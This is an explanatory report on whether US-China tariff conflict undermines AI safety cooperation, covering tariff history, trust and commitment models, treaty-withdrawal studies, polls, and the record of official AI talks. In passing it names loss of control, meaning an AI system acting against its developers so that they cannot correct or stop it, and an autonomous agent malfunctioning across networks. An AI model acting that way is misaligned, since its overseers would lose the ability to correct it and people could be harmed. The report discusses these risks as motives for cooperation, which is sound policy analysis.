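# Does US-China trade conflict undermine cooperation on AI safety?

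## What are the trade conflict and the AI safety cooperation in question?

The trade conflict between the United States and China began with American tariffs in 2018, peaked in April 2025, and has been paused by a temporary truce since that autumn. AI safety cooperation is joint or coordinated work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It ranges from simple warnings between governments to binding limits on what either may build. The same leaders handle both subjects, sometimes in the same document. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, and in the same statements promised to keep working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods.

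### Tariffs, export controls and the AI race

A tariff is a tax that an importer pays when goods enter the country. A 20% tariff on a $100,000 shipment of toys costs the importer $20,000. The toys still reach the shops, probably at a higher price. Governments use tariffs to protect domestic factories, raise revenue and put pressure on other governments.

An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of a product or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it, usually to keep it from a rival. The United States controls exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. China controls exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics.

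The AI race is a competition in which each country speeds up AI development for fear that the other will get ahead. Because it is not a policy, no president could end it by signing an order, and it would continue even if both countries dropped all their tariffs.

Tariffs, chip controls and the AI race affect AI very differently. A tariff on Christmas decorations takes nothing from a Chinese AI laboratory, but a ban on chip sales reduces its computing power, and Beijing may reasonably conclude that the ban was meant to hold its laboratories back. The race gives each side a motive to keep useful knowledge to itself, whatever the state of trade. The trade war could therefore be hurting AI cooperation through chip controls but not through tariffs, or the reverse.

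In practice the two governments mix tariffs and export controls. China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, as Fortune reports, and a truce that autumn suspended some of both. Officials also mix them in their statements. In July 2026 Beijing condemned a new round of American tariffs and rejected allegations that Chinese companies had trained their AI models on American systems, according to Xu's *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry responded to a US government advisory about new Chinese business laws by complaining about American export controls, sanctions and barriers to market access, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

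Still, tariffs and chip export controls can change independently. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a US rule tightening China's access to advanced AI chips took effect (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026), but the tariff truce held.

### Why rivals might cooperate, and in what forms

The US and Chinese governments can both want protection against AI going wrong, even if they dislike each other. The clearest example is an accident in which a software agent acting on its own across computer networks malfunctions and causes harm across borders. The country that notices first may be able to warn the other in time. Neither government gains, either, if a criminal or terrorist group uses an AI model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen, whichever country the model came from.

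Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Its strength as a motive for cooperation depends on how likely each government thinks it is, so it is less dependable than the fear of terrorists. Military miscalculation is another risk. A commander might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack, or automated systems on both sides might escalate faster than people can intervene. The September summit paired the AI channel with a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which suggests that officials see the problems as somewhat related.

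These motives can support very different amounts of cooperation. From cheap to costly, the main forms are:

1. Exchanging views. Officials or experts tell each other what worries them. Diplomats call meetings between government representatives official talks, or Track 1. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, former officials or company staff who cannot commit a government. Either kind costs little beyond time and some political exposure at home.
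2. Warnings. Each government tells the other about a serious AI incident through an agreed line, the incident channel. The sender admits that something went wrong, and may reveal how it found out. The receiver has to believe the message and have somebody on duty to act on it.
3. Shared test methods. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Two countries can agree on how to test whether a model helps with building a biological weapon, say, without handing each other the model. They do give something away, since a good test for dangerous knowledge contains hints of that knowledge.
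4. Parallel rules. Each government imposes similar duties on its own companies, with or without a treaty. If the other side then fails to enforce its half, the companies that complied have lost ground for nothing.
5. Verified limits. Both sides accept a ceiling on what they train or deploy, and each can check that the other keeps to it. Verification means checking without relying on the other party's word, and for AI that might require access to data centres or chips that both countries treat as secrets.

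The two governments' September 2026 agreements belong to the first two forms. Besides the incident channel, they scheduled an official AI dialogue for November, a successor to earlier, intermittent talks. The Trump administration calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, but uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas in most other writing superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

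Because trade and AI now come up at the same summits, either government could also make progress on one depend on concessions in the other. Negotiators call this issue linkage. A joint announcement that covers both topics does not prove linkage, because it can include items that did not depend on each other.

### From the first tariffs to the truce

Trump's first administration imposed the original tariffs in 2018, after investigating Chinese practices on technology transfer and intellectual property under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows tariffs against a country that the US government finds to have engaged in unreasonable or discriminatory trade practices. China retaliated, and both sides escalated through 2019. A partial agreement known as Phase One halted the escalation in January 2020 but left most of the tariffs in place. Joe Biden's administration kept them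 and raised several, and importers were still paying them in December 2026.

The second round moved much faster. After returning to office in 2025, Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that he interpreted as letting him set tariffs without a prior investigation or hearing. In February and March he imposed an additional 20% tariff on Chinese goods over the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid whose chemical ingredients come largely from China. In early April he announced a further "reciprocal" tariff of 34%, and China matched it. Within days both governments had raised their 34% tariffs to 125%. The fentanyl tariff brought the total for new American tariffs to 145%. Rates this high make a great deal of trade unprofitable.

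Negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025 and agreed to lower tariffs. They issued the first joint US-China statement on trade in many years, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). Each side returned to the original 34% tariff, suspended 24 percentage points of it for 90 days and kept the remaining 10. The 24 and 10 point figures still appear in Chinese tariff notices.

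The pause nearly collapsed that October. China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths on 9 October, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Talks in Kuala Lumpur later that month produced the outline of a settlement, now known as the trade truce, which Trump and Xi concluded in South Korea at the end of October.

Under the truce, the United States halved its fentanyl tariff to 10%, according to the law-firm alert *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025). The reciprocal tariff was to stay at 10% until 10 November 2026, according to EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025). Together the two emergency tariffs came to 20%. A court ruling ended the reciprocal tariff months early. China agreed to suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025 and the rare-earth controls of 9 October, according to NCC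 Washington Report's *President Trump Announces Trade and Economic Deal with China* (2025). It also promised to buy large amounts of American soybeans.

The two governments described the rare-earth terms differently. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. China has since granted only temporary waivers, and a year later rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, AsiaOne reports.

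### The court ruling and what replaced the emergency tariffs

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not bypass Congress and impose across-the-board tariffs by declaring an economic emergency (Marketplace, *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more*, 2026). The ruling removed the legal basis for both the fentanyl and the reciprocal tariffs, on China and on other countries. The administration then began rebuilding them under other laws.

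The United States used Section 122 of the Trade Act as a stopgap, which allowed it to impose an import surcharge for up to 150 days. The surcharge expired on 24 July 2026. That same day, the United States imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on goods from dozens of economies under Section 301, according to Xinhua's *U.S. to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026). The stated reason was forced labour. American Action Forum's *The New Section 301 Tariff Regime* describes a recommendation to apply the higher rate to countries that do not effectively ban imports made with forced labour. China objected but held off on retaliating.

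On 11 March, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) opened a second investigation against China, the European Union and others, over "structural excess capacity". This is the American charge that foreign industrial policy leads factories to make more than the world can absorb. The law firm Thompson Hine wrote in *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) that trade specialists had expected the investigation since the court ruling.

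The outcome, on 25 November 2026, was a proposed 20% tariff on most Chinese imports, which would be added to the 2018 tariffs but not to the forced-labour ones. Brown (2026) reports in *Trump prepares new round of tariffs on China, other U.S. trading partners* that officials set the rate to preserve the truce. The rate matches the combined total of the two emergency tariffs that the court struck down, which supports this account. A senior official also told Brown that the rate could rise to 40% if talks break down or China fails to keep its commitments.

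Tariffs under Section 301 take longer to impose than tariffs under the emergency law did. Section 301 requires an investigation, public comment and usually a hearing, so importers get months of notice, compared with days in April 2025.

### The extension, the $30 billion plan and the Board of Trade

The truce was due to lapse on 10 November 2026. Negotiators meeting in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September agreed to extend it by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the extension would give both sides "more time to see what we can do on the economic front".

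China's half of the extension covers much besides tariffs. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists waivers from export controls on certain critical minerals, the suspension of measures against 11 American firms on one Chinese blacklist and 16 on another, and a continued halt to special port fees on US-linked ships. The United States extended 178 exemptions from the older Section 301 tariffs and its own suspension of measures against Chinese shipping, both through 9 January. It also held back, through 10 January, a rule that would apply export controls to affiliates of companies already on its restricted lists.

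Separately, the two sides plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports each. On 28 September they published lists of non-sensitive goods, such as American hair products and Chinese toys, according to Scripps News' *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on tariff cuts, trade, investment* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the listed products would lose every additional tariff and return to the ordinary rate that World Trade Organization members charge one another. The cuts had not taken effect by 26 November. That day, a Chinese spokesman was still urging Washington to speed up its internal procedures, though he acknowledged that the US had exempted the listed goods from its proposed 20% tariff, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies*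 (2026).

The Board of Trade is the standing body meant to manage the trade conflict. It came out of the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, but in late July officials were still settling its structure and functions, according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026). The White House declared it in operation during the September summit. It first met by video on 13 November, and an agriculture working group is to follow, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* (董, 2026) lists tariffs, the $30 billion arrangement and farm trade on the agenda, but not AI.

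Leaving aside ordinary customs duties and American tariffs on particular sectors such as steel, the main tariffs in early December 2026 were as follows.

| Tariff | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US, Section 301 tariffs dating from 2018 | Mostly 7.5% or 25%, higher on a few goods | In force, with 178 exemptions through 9 January 2027 |
| US, Section 301 forced-labour tariffs | 10% to 12.5%, depending on the country | In force since 24 July 2026 |
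| US, Section 301 excess-capacity tariff | 20% on most Chinese goods | Proposed on 25 November 2026 |
| China, additional tariff on US goods | 10% | In force |
| China, further additional tariff on US goods | 24% | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The average tariff is less certain. American tariffs on Chinese goods average about 22.8%, and the November proposal would add 5.9 points, according to an unnamed research note summarised in 中财网's *美国对华加征关税落地 中国出口韧性超预期* (2026). The sourcing is weak, but an increase of that size is plausible because the new 20% tariff would not be added to the forced-labour tariff. Products already subject to other import taxes would face a much higher combined rate of 45%, according to Marketplace.

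Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Florida, where AsiaOne expects any further extension of the truce to be settled. The truce expires on 10 January, and the American hearing on the new tariffs follows on 25 January. Marketplace estimates that the tariffs will therefore start in February or March, although the official who briefed Brown said January was possible. China has said it will adjust its own tariffs in response to what Washington does.

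## How do tariffs and sudden policy changes affect trust between states?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods steeply, dropped most of the increase, lost the legal basis for the rest and proposed a replacement under another law. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington wants to harm China and will exploit any deal it signs, or that Washington signs in good faith but its policies rarely last long enough for anyone to rely on them.

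Doubting American intentions and doubting that American policy will last both discourage cooperation, but they have different remedies. Someone who doubts American intentions needs to see Washington do something a hostile government would not do. This would do little to reassure someone who doubts that the policy will last, because the president may change his mind, lose in court or leave office. The reversals suggest instability more than hostility. A government determined to weaken China would have had less reason to cut tariffs by 115 percentage points in Geneva, although the tariffs were also hurting American importers. American officials likewise have to judge whether China is hostile or just unpredictable, since it reversed course on its rare-earth controls within weeks.

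### How costly gestures build trust

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is the best-known account of how distrustful states can learn to cooperate, and he developed it further in a 2005 book. Kydd, a political scientist, treats trust as one government's estimate of the probability that the other prefers returning cooperation to exploiting it.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) illustrates the model with simple numbers. A benign government gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it, so it does best by cooperating when the other side does. A hostile government gets 2 for exploiting the other side and only 1 for mutual cooperation, so it never cooperates in a single encounter. If a benign government thinks its counterpart is also benign with probability p, it expects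 2p − (1 − p) from cooperating and p from refusing, so it cooperates only if p is above one half. Two benign governments that each put p at 0.4 will therefore end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

Kydd's solution is for two governments to interact twice, first for smaller stakes and then for larger ones. If the first stakes are trivial, a hostile government will cooperate too, to lure the other into exposing itself later. If they are very high, even a benign government will not take the risk. In a range between these extremes, benign governments cooperate and hostile ones do not, because only a hostile government gives up a chance to exploit the other side by cooperating. Cooperation at that level is a costly signal, and the other side can safely take it as evidence of benign intent. Kydd concluded that this range always exists, however little trust there is at the start, though lower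 trust requires a smaller first step.

By this reasoning, the planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods should build little trust, because they cover only non-sensitive products and a hostile government would have made the same offer. Washington would learn far more about Beijing's intentions from a permanent end to China's rare-earth controls, because Beijing would be giving up its most effective source of leverage in the trade dispute.

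Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired them at random, set cash payoffs that made each player benign or hostile, and told them their partner had a one-in-three, one-in-two or two-in-three chance of being benign. They then played two rounds, with first-round stakes between 0.2 and 2 times those of the second. The pattern across 8,046 observations matched Kydd's. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and pairs of benign players cooperated best after a first round with intermediate stakes.

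When players started with one-in-three odds that their partner was benign, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after middling first-round stakes. Low initial trust therefore reduced cooperation much more than Kydd had predicted, even though Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured his theory. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments with intelligence agencies and years of experience of each other. But the students often failed to cooperate even with clear rules and tiny stakes, so diplomats probably don't find it easy either.

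Kydd also assumes that both governments see cooperation as a way to build trust. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that this is a Western habit, and that Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperating at all. Taken literally, that would rule out any AI agreement until the trade conflict ended. But Xiao also recommends limited technical cooperation that does not depend on trust, and six months later Beijing agreed to the incident channel. The cultural difference may affect how far China will cooperate, but it has not prevented an initial agreement.

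### How much trust a deal needs

How much trust a government needs depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a state gains B if the other side honours a deal, loses L if the other side betrays it, and gets nothing if it stays out. If it thinks the probability of the other side honouring the deal is p, its expected gain is p × B − (1 − p) × L. This is positive when p is greater than L/(B + L).

The figures below are invented. The ambitious deal might open sensitive facilities to foreign inspectors, and the narrow one might be an exchange of basic warnings about accidents.

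| | Gain if honoured (B) | Loss if betrayed (L) | Trust needed | Expected value at p = 0.8 | Expected value at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious deal | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Narrow deal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.75 | +0.5 |

If p falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the ambitious deal is no longer worth making. The narrow deal loses some of its value but is still well worth making, and would remain worth making until p fell to 0.2.

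Perceived intentions do not have to change for p to fall that far. The other side will honour a deal only if it meant the promise and its policy survives. A government that is 90% sure of the other's sincerity, but gives the policy only a two-in-three chance of lasting, would put p at 0.6. Tariff reversals could therefore sink an ambitious AI agreement even if Beijing's opinion of American motives stayed the same.

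A deal on a narrow subject can still carry a large loss. If a warning about an AI incident reveals how the sender detected it, L might be 3 rather than 0.25, and the trust needed rises to 0.75, the same as for the ambitious deal. But distrust can also increase the gain from some agreements. Xiao points out in *Beyond the AI Race* that a malfunctioning AI system may be hard to distinguish from a deliberate attack, and that suspicious governments are more likely to assume an attack. A communication line for explaining accidents is therefore worth more to suspicious governments than to friendly ones.

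### Promises that may not last

A government can make a promise sincerely and still be unable to assure others that it will want to keep it three years later. Political scientists call this the problem of credible commitment. It is acute for the United States, where a new president can undo much of what the last one agreed to. After Trump withdrew from the UN climate convention, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that presidents' freedom to leave and rejoin major agreements at will makes American foreign relations deeply unstable. China has the same problem even though Xi faces no election, because no court or legislature would hold him to a bargain.

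A repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect of short-lived policies. Each year, two states choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and its partner gets less than 1. In a single year, betrayal gives a state the higher payoff whatever the other does. Over many years, a state that betrays its partner gives up future cooperation. How much that loss matters to the state depends on its discount factor, d, which is the value today of one unit of payoff next year. With d = 0.9, a gain of 10 next year counts as 9 now.

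Suppose each state cooperates until the other betrays it, and never again after that. Steady cooperation is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor. Betrayal brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. A discount factor of 0.9 is well above this threshold.

Suppose each year's policy continues into the next with probability q, and that once it ends, earlier good behaviour brings no further benefit. Future cooperation is then worth less, so the discount factor becomes 0.9 × q. If q is 0.8, a policy lasts five years on average, the discount factor is 0.72, and cooperation holds. If q is 0.5, the average policy lasts two years, the discount factor is 0.45, and each state does better to betray at once. The break-even value of q is about 0.56. The payoffs are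 the same in both cases, so cooperation can fail without either state becoming more hostile.

It is unrealistic to assume that states punish a betrayal forever. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, observe that states almost never abandon a treaty and refuse to negotiate another, and that the penalties written into agreements are usually weak. If a betrayed state stops cooperating for only two years, the discount factor must be at least 0.62 for cooperation to last, so real governments probably need more stability than the simple calculation implies.

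Section 301's slower procedure may help trust a little, since it makes American tariff policy harder to overturn within a week. But it does not bind the next president or stop this one from starting another investigation.

### Whether distrust over trade spreads to other subjects

So far p and q have referred to a single deal. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American promise about AI has to judge whether broken promises about tariffs are relevant.

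According to Downs and Jones, most scholars of their time thought that a state has one general reputation, so breaking any agreement damages its standing in all the others. These scholars used the fear of that damage to explain why states keep inconvenient promises when no world police force can make them.

Downs and Jones argue that states have several reputations, because the same state can be reliable about one kind of agreement and unreliable about another, and its partners have good reason to judge each kind separately. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its bills to NATO, and officials at each organisation planned according to its record of paying them. NATO allies fought Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia together while quarrelling over banana imports. On this theory, when a state breaks an agreement, its partners lower their expectations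 only for other agreements that similar shocks would make burdensome and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

Downs and Jones draw partly on Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), in which Mercer is even more sceptical about the importance of reputation. He studied reputations for resolve, meaning the willingness to risk war, and found that American and Soviet leaders did not seem to use an adversary's behaviour in one area to predict its behaviour in another. They judged the immediate situation, or perhaps the history of the particular relationship. Downs and Jones agree with much of this but still think reputation matters within limits.

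Downs and Jones's theory implies that tariffs do less damage to trust on AI when their cause doesn't also affect AI commitments. A recession, for example, increases the pressure for tariffs but has no obvious bearing on whether a government would report a runaway software agent. But many of the tariff changes of 2025 came from the discretion of one president, who also decides the future of the AI dialogue, so a Chinese official could reasonably see the same source of instability behind both. The relative value of the agreements matters as well. If Washington broke a trade truce that it valued highly, Beijing would have reason to doubt an AI arrangement that Washington valued less, whereas a lapse in the AI dialogue would give Beijing little reason to doubt the truce. Downs and Jones also suspect that trade agreements have unusually wide effects on reputation, though they concede that there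 is little evidence on this.

They distinguish loss of reputation from what they call a linkage penalty, which matters for interpreting the record of US-China talks. A government that has lost trust pulls back where another betrayal would hurt it most, while one imposing a penalty pulls back where this hurts the offender most. If China responded to a new tariff by withholding technical details from an AI exchange, distrust would be the more likely reason. If it cancelled a meeting that the White House wanted, that would look more like a penalty, which Beijing could drop as soon as it got what it was after.

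### What happens after a state leaves a treaty

The best statistical evidence on whether breaking one commitment harms cooperation on others comes from treaty withdrawals. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, used United Nations records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 to identify 222 cases in which one state was the first to leave a treaty and others stayed. He then counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other states joined. Using difference-in-differences, he compared the change in this count among fellow members of the abandoned treaty with the change among similar states that had never been members.

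Schmidt found that after a state withdrew from a treaty, the other members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with it over the next seven years. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members did not change their behaviour, although they knew about the withdrawal too. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that withdrawing damages a state's reputation with everyone who hears about it. Schmidt concludes that states react much more to commitments broken to them than to commitments broken to others, and China has experienced many American tariff reversals first-hand.

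Withdrawals from economic or security treaties also reduced later cooperation on human rights and the environment, a spillover that Downs and Jones would not have expected in most cases. The effect in the opposite direction was weaker and may have begun before the withdrawal. The spillover shrank when Schmidt excluded treaties that covered both kinds of subject, so its size is uncertain. Withdrawals by major powers did more harm than those by smaller states.

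An effect of 8% is real but modest, and most cooperation would continue despite it. It also comes from formal multilateral treaties. Schmidt left out bilateral agreements because the records often do not show which side ended them. The records also omit states that stop complying without announcing it. The trade truce and the AI incident channel are both bilateral, and neither is a treaty. Joining a convention with a state also takes much less trust than telling it that one of your AI systems has failed.

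For security cooperation, the evidence is thinner still. Only nine of Schmidt's 222 withdrawals were from security treaties, and he analysed them together with the economic ones because both kinds tend to directly harm the remaining members. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington thesis covering more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, also finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Because he had so few security cases, Schmidt also closely studied France's 1966 withdrawal from NATO's status of forces agreement. American and West German officials sought tougher terms from France as punishment, although President Lyndon Johnson had ordered them not to. France's allies entered fewer treaties with it for several years, but the numbers recovered by 1972. However, these were allies who felt let down, and the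 United States and China never had an alliance. None of this work measures how a broken tariff deal affects security cooperation between two rivals, or cooperation on AI.

### Trade policy uncertainty in 2025 and 2026

The *Trade Policy Uncertainty (TPU) Index*, by Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues, estimates uncertainty from the share of articles in seven newspapers, six American and one British, that use words about trade policy and uncertainty together. *From text to trouble* (Schröder, 2025), an analysis for the European Central Bank (ECB), puts the share at a record of around 10% in April 2025. Uncertainty then eased, but in 2026 the ECB still considered it high by historical standards and thought further episodes of it likely, citing renewed US-China tensions.

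Schröder warns that the peak is misleading because many articles mentioned tariffs while discussing something else, such as the oil price or a war, and others reported on tariffs already in force. After he statistically removed the influence of such factors, the spikes of 2025 were only a fifth as high. They still exceeded those of the first trade war, but by a smaller margin.

A related monthly index, Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, draws on more than 2,000 American newspapers. Its trade policy series rose from 195 in October 2024, just before Trump's re-election, to 2,584 in February 2025, when he imposed the first fentanyl tariff. From May to September 2026 it ranged between about 1,210 and 1,630. In September, when negotiators extended the truce, it was 1,401, about seven times its October 2024 level.

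So a year of truce did not make American trade policy look predictable again. But both indexes cover trade with every country and are based on what journalists write for American and British readers. A Chinese negotiator who talks to the US Treasury every month may have a quite different view of how long the truce will last. The figures are not enough to estimate q, but they suggest that it has fallen since 2024.

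### How Americans and Chinese see each other

Americans' opinion of China has improved during the trade war, so the conflict has not simply worsened opinion in both countries. In a survey of 3,507 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found in March 2026 that 27% had a favourable view of China, six points more than a year earlier and nearly double the figure for 2023. But trust is still low. Only 17% had confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026), and 60% lacked confidence in Trump's handling of China.

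The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports similar findings. In two surveys of about 1,000 adults each, 21% called China an adversary, down from 29% in 2021, and 66% thought the tariffs had harmed the American economy. Support for higher tariffs on China fell from 55% in autumn 2024 to 38%. Yet 69% wanted to keep sensitive technology away from China. Many Americans seem to have turned against the tariffs without becoming more willing to share technology, so ending the trade war would not necessarily make them more open to close cooperation on AI.

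Chinese opinion moved in the other direction. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, a survey project with Emory University, asked 1,428 people in July and August 2025 whether the United States threatened China's national security, and 61% agreed. In a second round, between late October and the end of the year, 73% of 2,506 people agreed. Average warmth towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100. Among those who saw a threat, 80% named international economics and trade as a source, just behind Taiwan at 83%. The second round began not long after the rare-earth crisis and days before Trump and Xi concluded their truce.

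The first round was a pilot that the researchers used to refine their questions, and neither round dates from before the trade war. In a separate poll conducted between April and June 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents already did not consider the United States a friend (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*). All these polls track opinion over time and are not experiments, so they cannot separate the effect of tariffs from that of Taiwan, chip controls or threats to student visas.

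Chinese respondents were still willing to cooperate despite their distrust. In the later round, 75% saw common interests with the United States in trade, 71% in global security and 68% in technological innovation. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* adds that 57% expected an eventual balanced trade deal, while 62% wanted their government to retaliate in a new trade war even if this damaged China's economy. These views leave Beijing free to negotiate or retaliate.

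Arias, a political scientist at Lehigh University, finds that public support abroad for cooperation remains largely intact when the United States leaves an international agreement, and that the withdrawal mainly influences the president's own supporters. Public opinion does not appear to be the main obstacle to cooperation, though it is only a loose guide to what governments will do, especially in China.

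### Keeping promises step by step

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official who now works at a Beijing think tank, told Reuters in November 2026 that the Chinese have learned their lesson and "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once", but will do it in steps. According to the report carried by AsiaOne, China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases.

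The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why this can make sense. With q at 0.5, a yearly exchange failed because the discount factor was only 0.45, below the 0.5 that cooperation needs. Suppose the two sides split the same exchange into four quarterly instalments, and each can see whether the other has delivered before sending the next. The discount factor from one quarter to the next is then the fourth root of 0.45, or about 0.82, far above 0.5. The policy is just as likely to collapse within the year, but neither side can steal more than one instalment before the other notices and stops.

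Kydd's theory implies that smaller instalments reveal less about a government's intentions, because a hostile government would be willing to make them too. Two governments could exchange small favours for years without learning whether a larger agreement was safe. Instalments also work only if each side can tell quickly whether the other has delivered, which is easy with soybeans and harder with a promise to report AI incidents.

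Beijing may also hold back part of a promise so that it has something to withdraw if Washington takes a harder line, a motive it could have even if it trusted the United States completely. American officials, who are still waiting for the farm goods and the rare earths, cannot easily tell whether China is being prudent, bargaining or acting in bad faith. If they assume bad faith, they lower their own estimate of p and have a reason to deliver in smaller instalments too.

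## Have official AI talks stopped and started with trade tensions?

Official US-China talks on AI have followed the trade conflict only loosely. The two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the same day the US raised tariffs, and their next in New York on 20 September 2026, when the trade truce was almost eleven months old. No session devoted to AI is known from the 28 months in between. The trade war of 2025 coincided with only about a third of that gap, the nine or so months from Trump's return to the truce. Joe Biden was still president for the first eight months, and the truce covered the last eleven.

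| Date | Trade conflict | Official AI talks | Other events that could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 14 May: US announces higher tariffs on $18 billion of Chinese goods | 14 May: first talks, in Geneva | Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold them |
| November 2024 | Trump wins election after promising much higher tariffs | 16 November: Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons | Biden is about to leave office |
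| January to October 2025 | Tariff war, partial pause in May, rare-earth crisis in October | None known | New US administration drops Biden's approach to AI safety |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | Truce | None known | April: Anthropic's Mythos model shows a jump in hacking ability |
| May 2026 | Truce | Beijing summit: agreement to start talks, no date | US accuses Chinese entities of stealing AI technology |
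| July 2026 | 24 July: new US tariffs of 10% to 12.5% | 21 July: Reuters reports a planned dialogue | Preparations for Xi's visit to Washington |
| September 2026 | Truce extended, $30 billion tariff plan | 20 September: New York talks. 24 and 25 September: Washington summit agrees AI dialogue and incident channel | Growing calls for AI regulation; Trump opposes guardrails |
| November 2026 | Truce; 25 November: US proposes a 20% tariff | 19 November: Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | New US chip rule, US supply chain pact with nine countries |

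### Geneva and Lima

Officials from the White House and State Department led the American delegation in Geneva, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The US reported that they discussed the risks of AI and that it complained about China's misuse of the technology. China reported that it called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

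The same day, Biden's White House announced that it would quadruple the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% and double the tariff on semiconductors to 50%, along with increases on steel, solar cells and other goods. Neither delegation walked out, which is good evidence that AI talks can survive a small, predictable tariff increase. The $18 billion of goods affected was about 4% of American imports from China, and the increases followed a review that had been under way since 2022. The Geneva meeting is weak evidence of how the talks would have fared at the height of the tariff war in April 2025.

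Officials discussed a second round of AI talks later in 2024, but it never took place. There is no sign that tariffs were the reason. When Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, it publicly blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. It is not known to have made a similar statement linking the AI talks to tariffs.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly identical words, which no later US-China statement on military AI has matched. The commitment was narrow, as it covered only nuclear weapons, left "control" undefined and included no verification. It probably required neither side to give up much, since neither was known to want a machine making that decision. But they reached the agreement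 despite the prospect of a far larger trade conflict, as Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier after promising tariffs of 60% or more on Chinese goods.

### The gap in 2025

The absence of official AI talks in 2025 fits the idea that trade conflict stops them. Presidents have made or endorsed most US-China commitments on AI at summits, so a trade crisis could plausibly prevent an AI agreement by causing a summit to be cancelled. During the rare-earth crisis that October, Trump said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi as planned.

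However, American AI policy changed before tariffs did. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025 and ordered the first fentanyl tariff almost two weeks later. In February Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In July the administration's AI action plan called for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI. Officials with these priorities might well have let the Geneva talks lapse even if tariffs had not changed.

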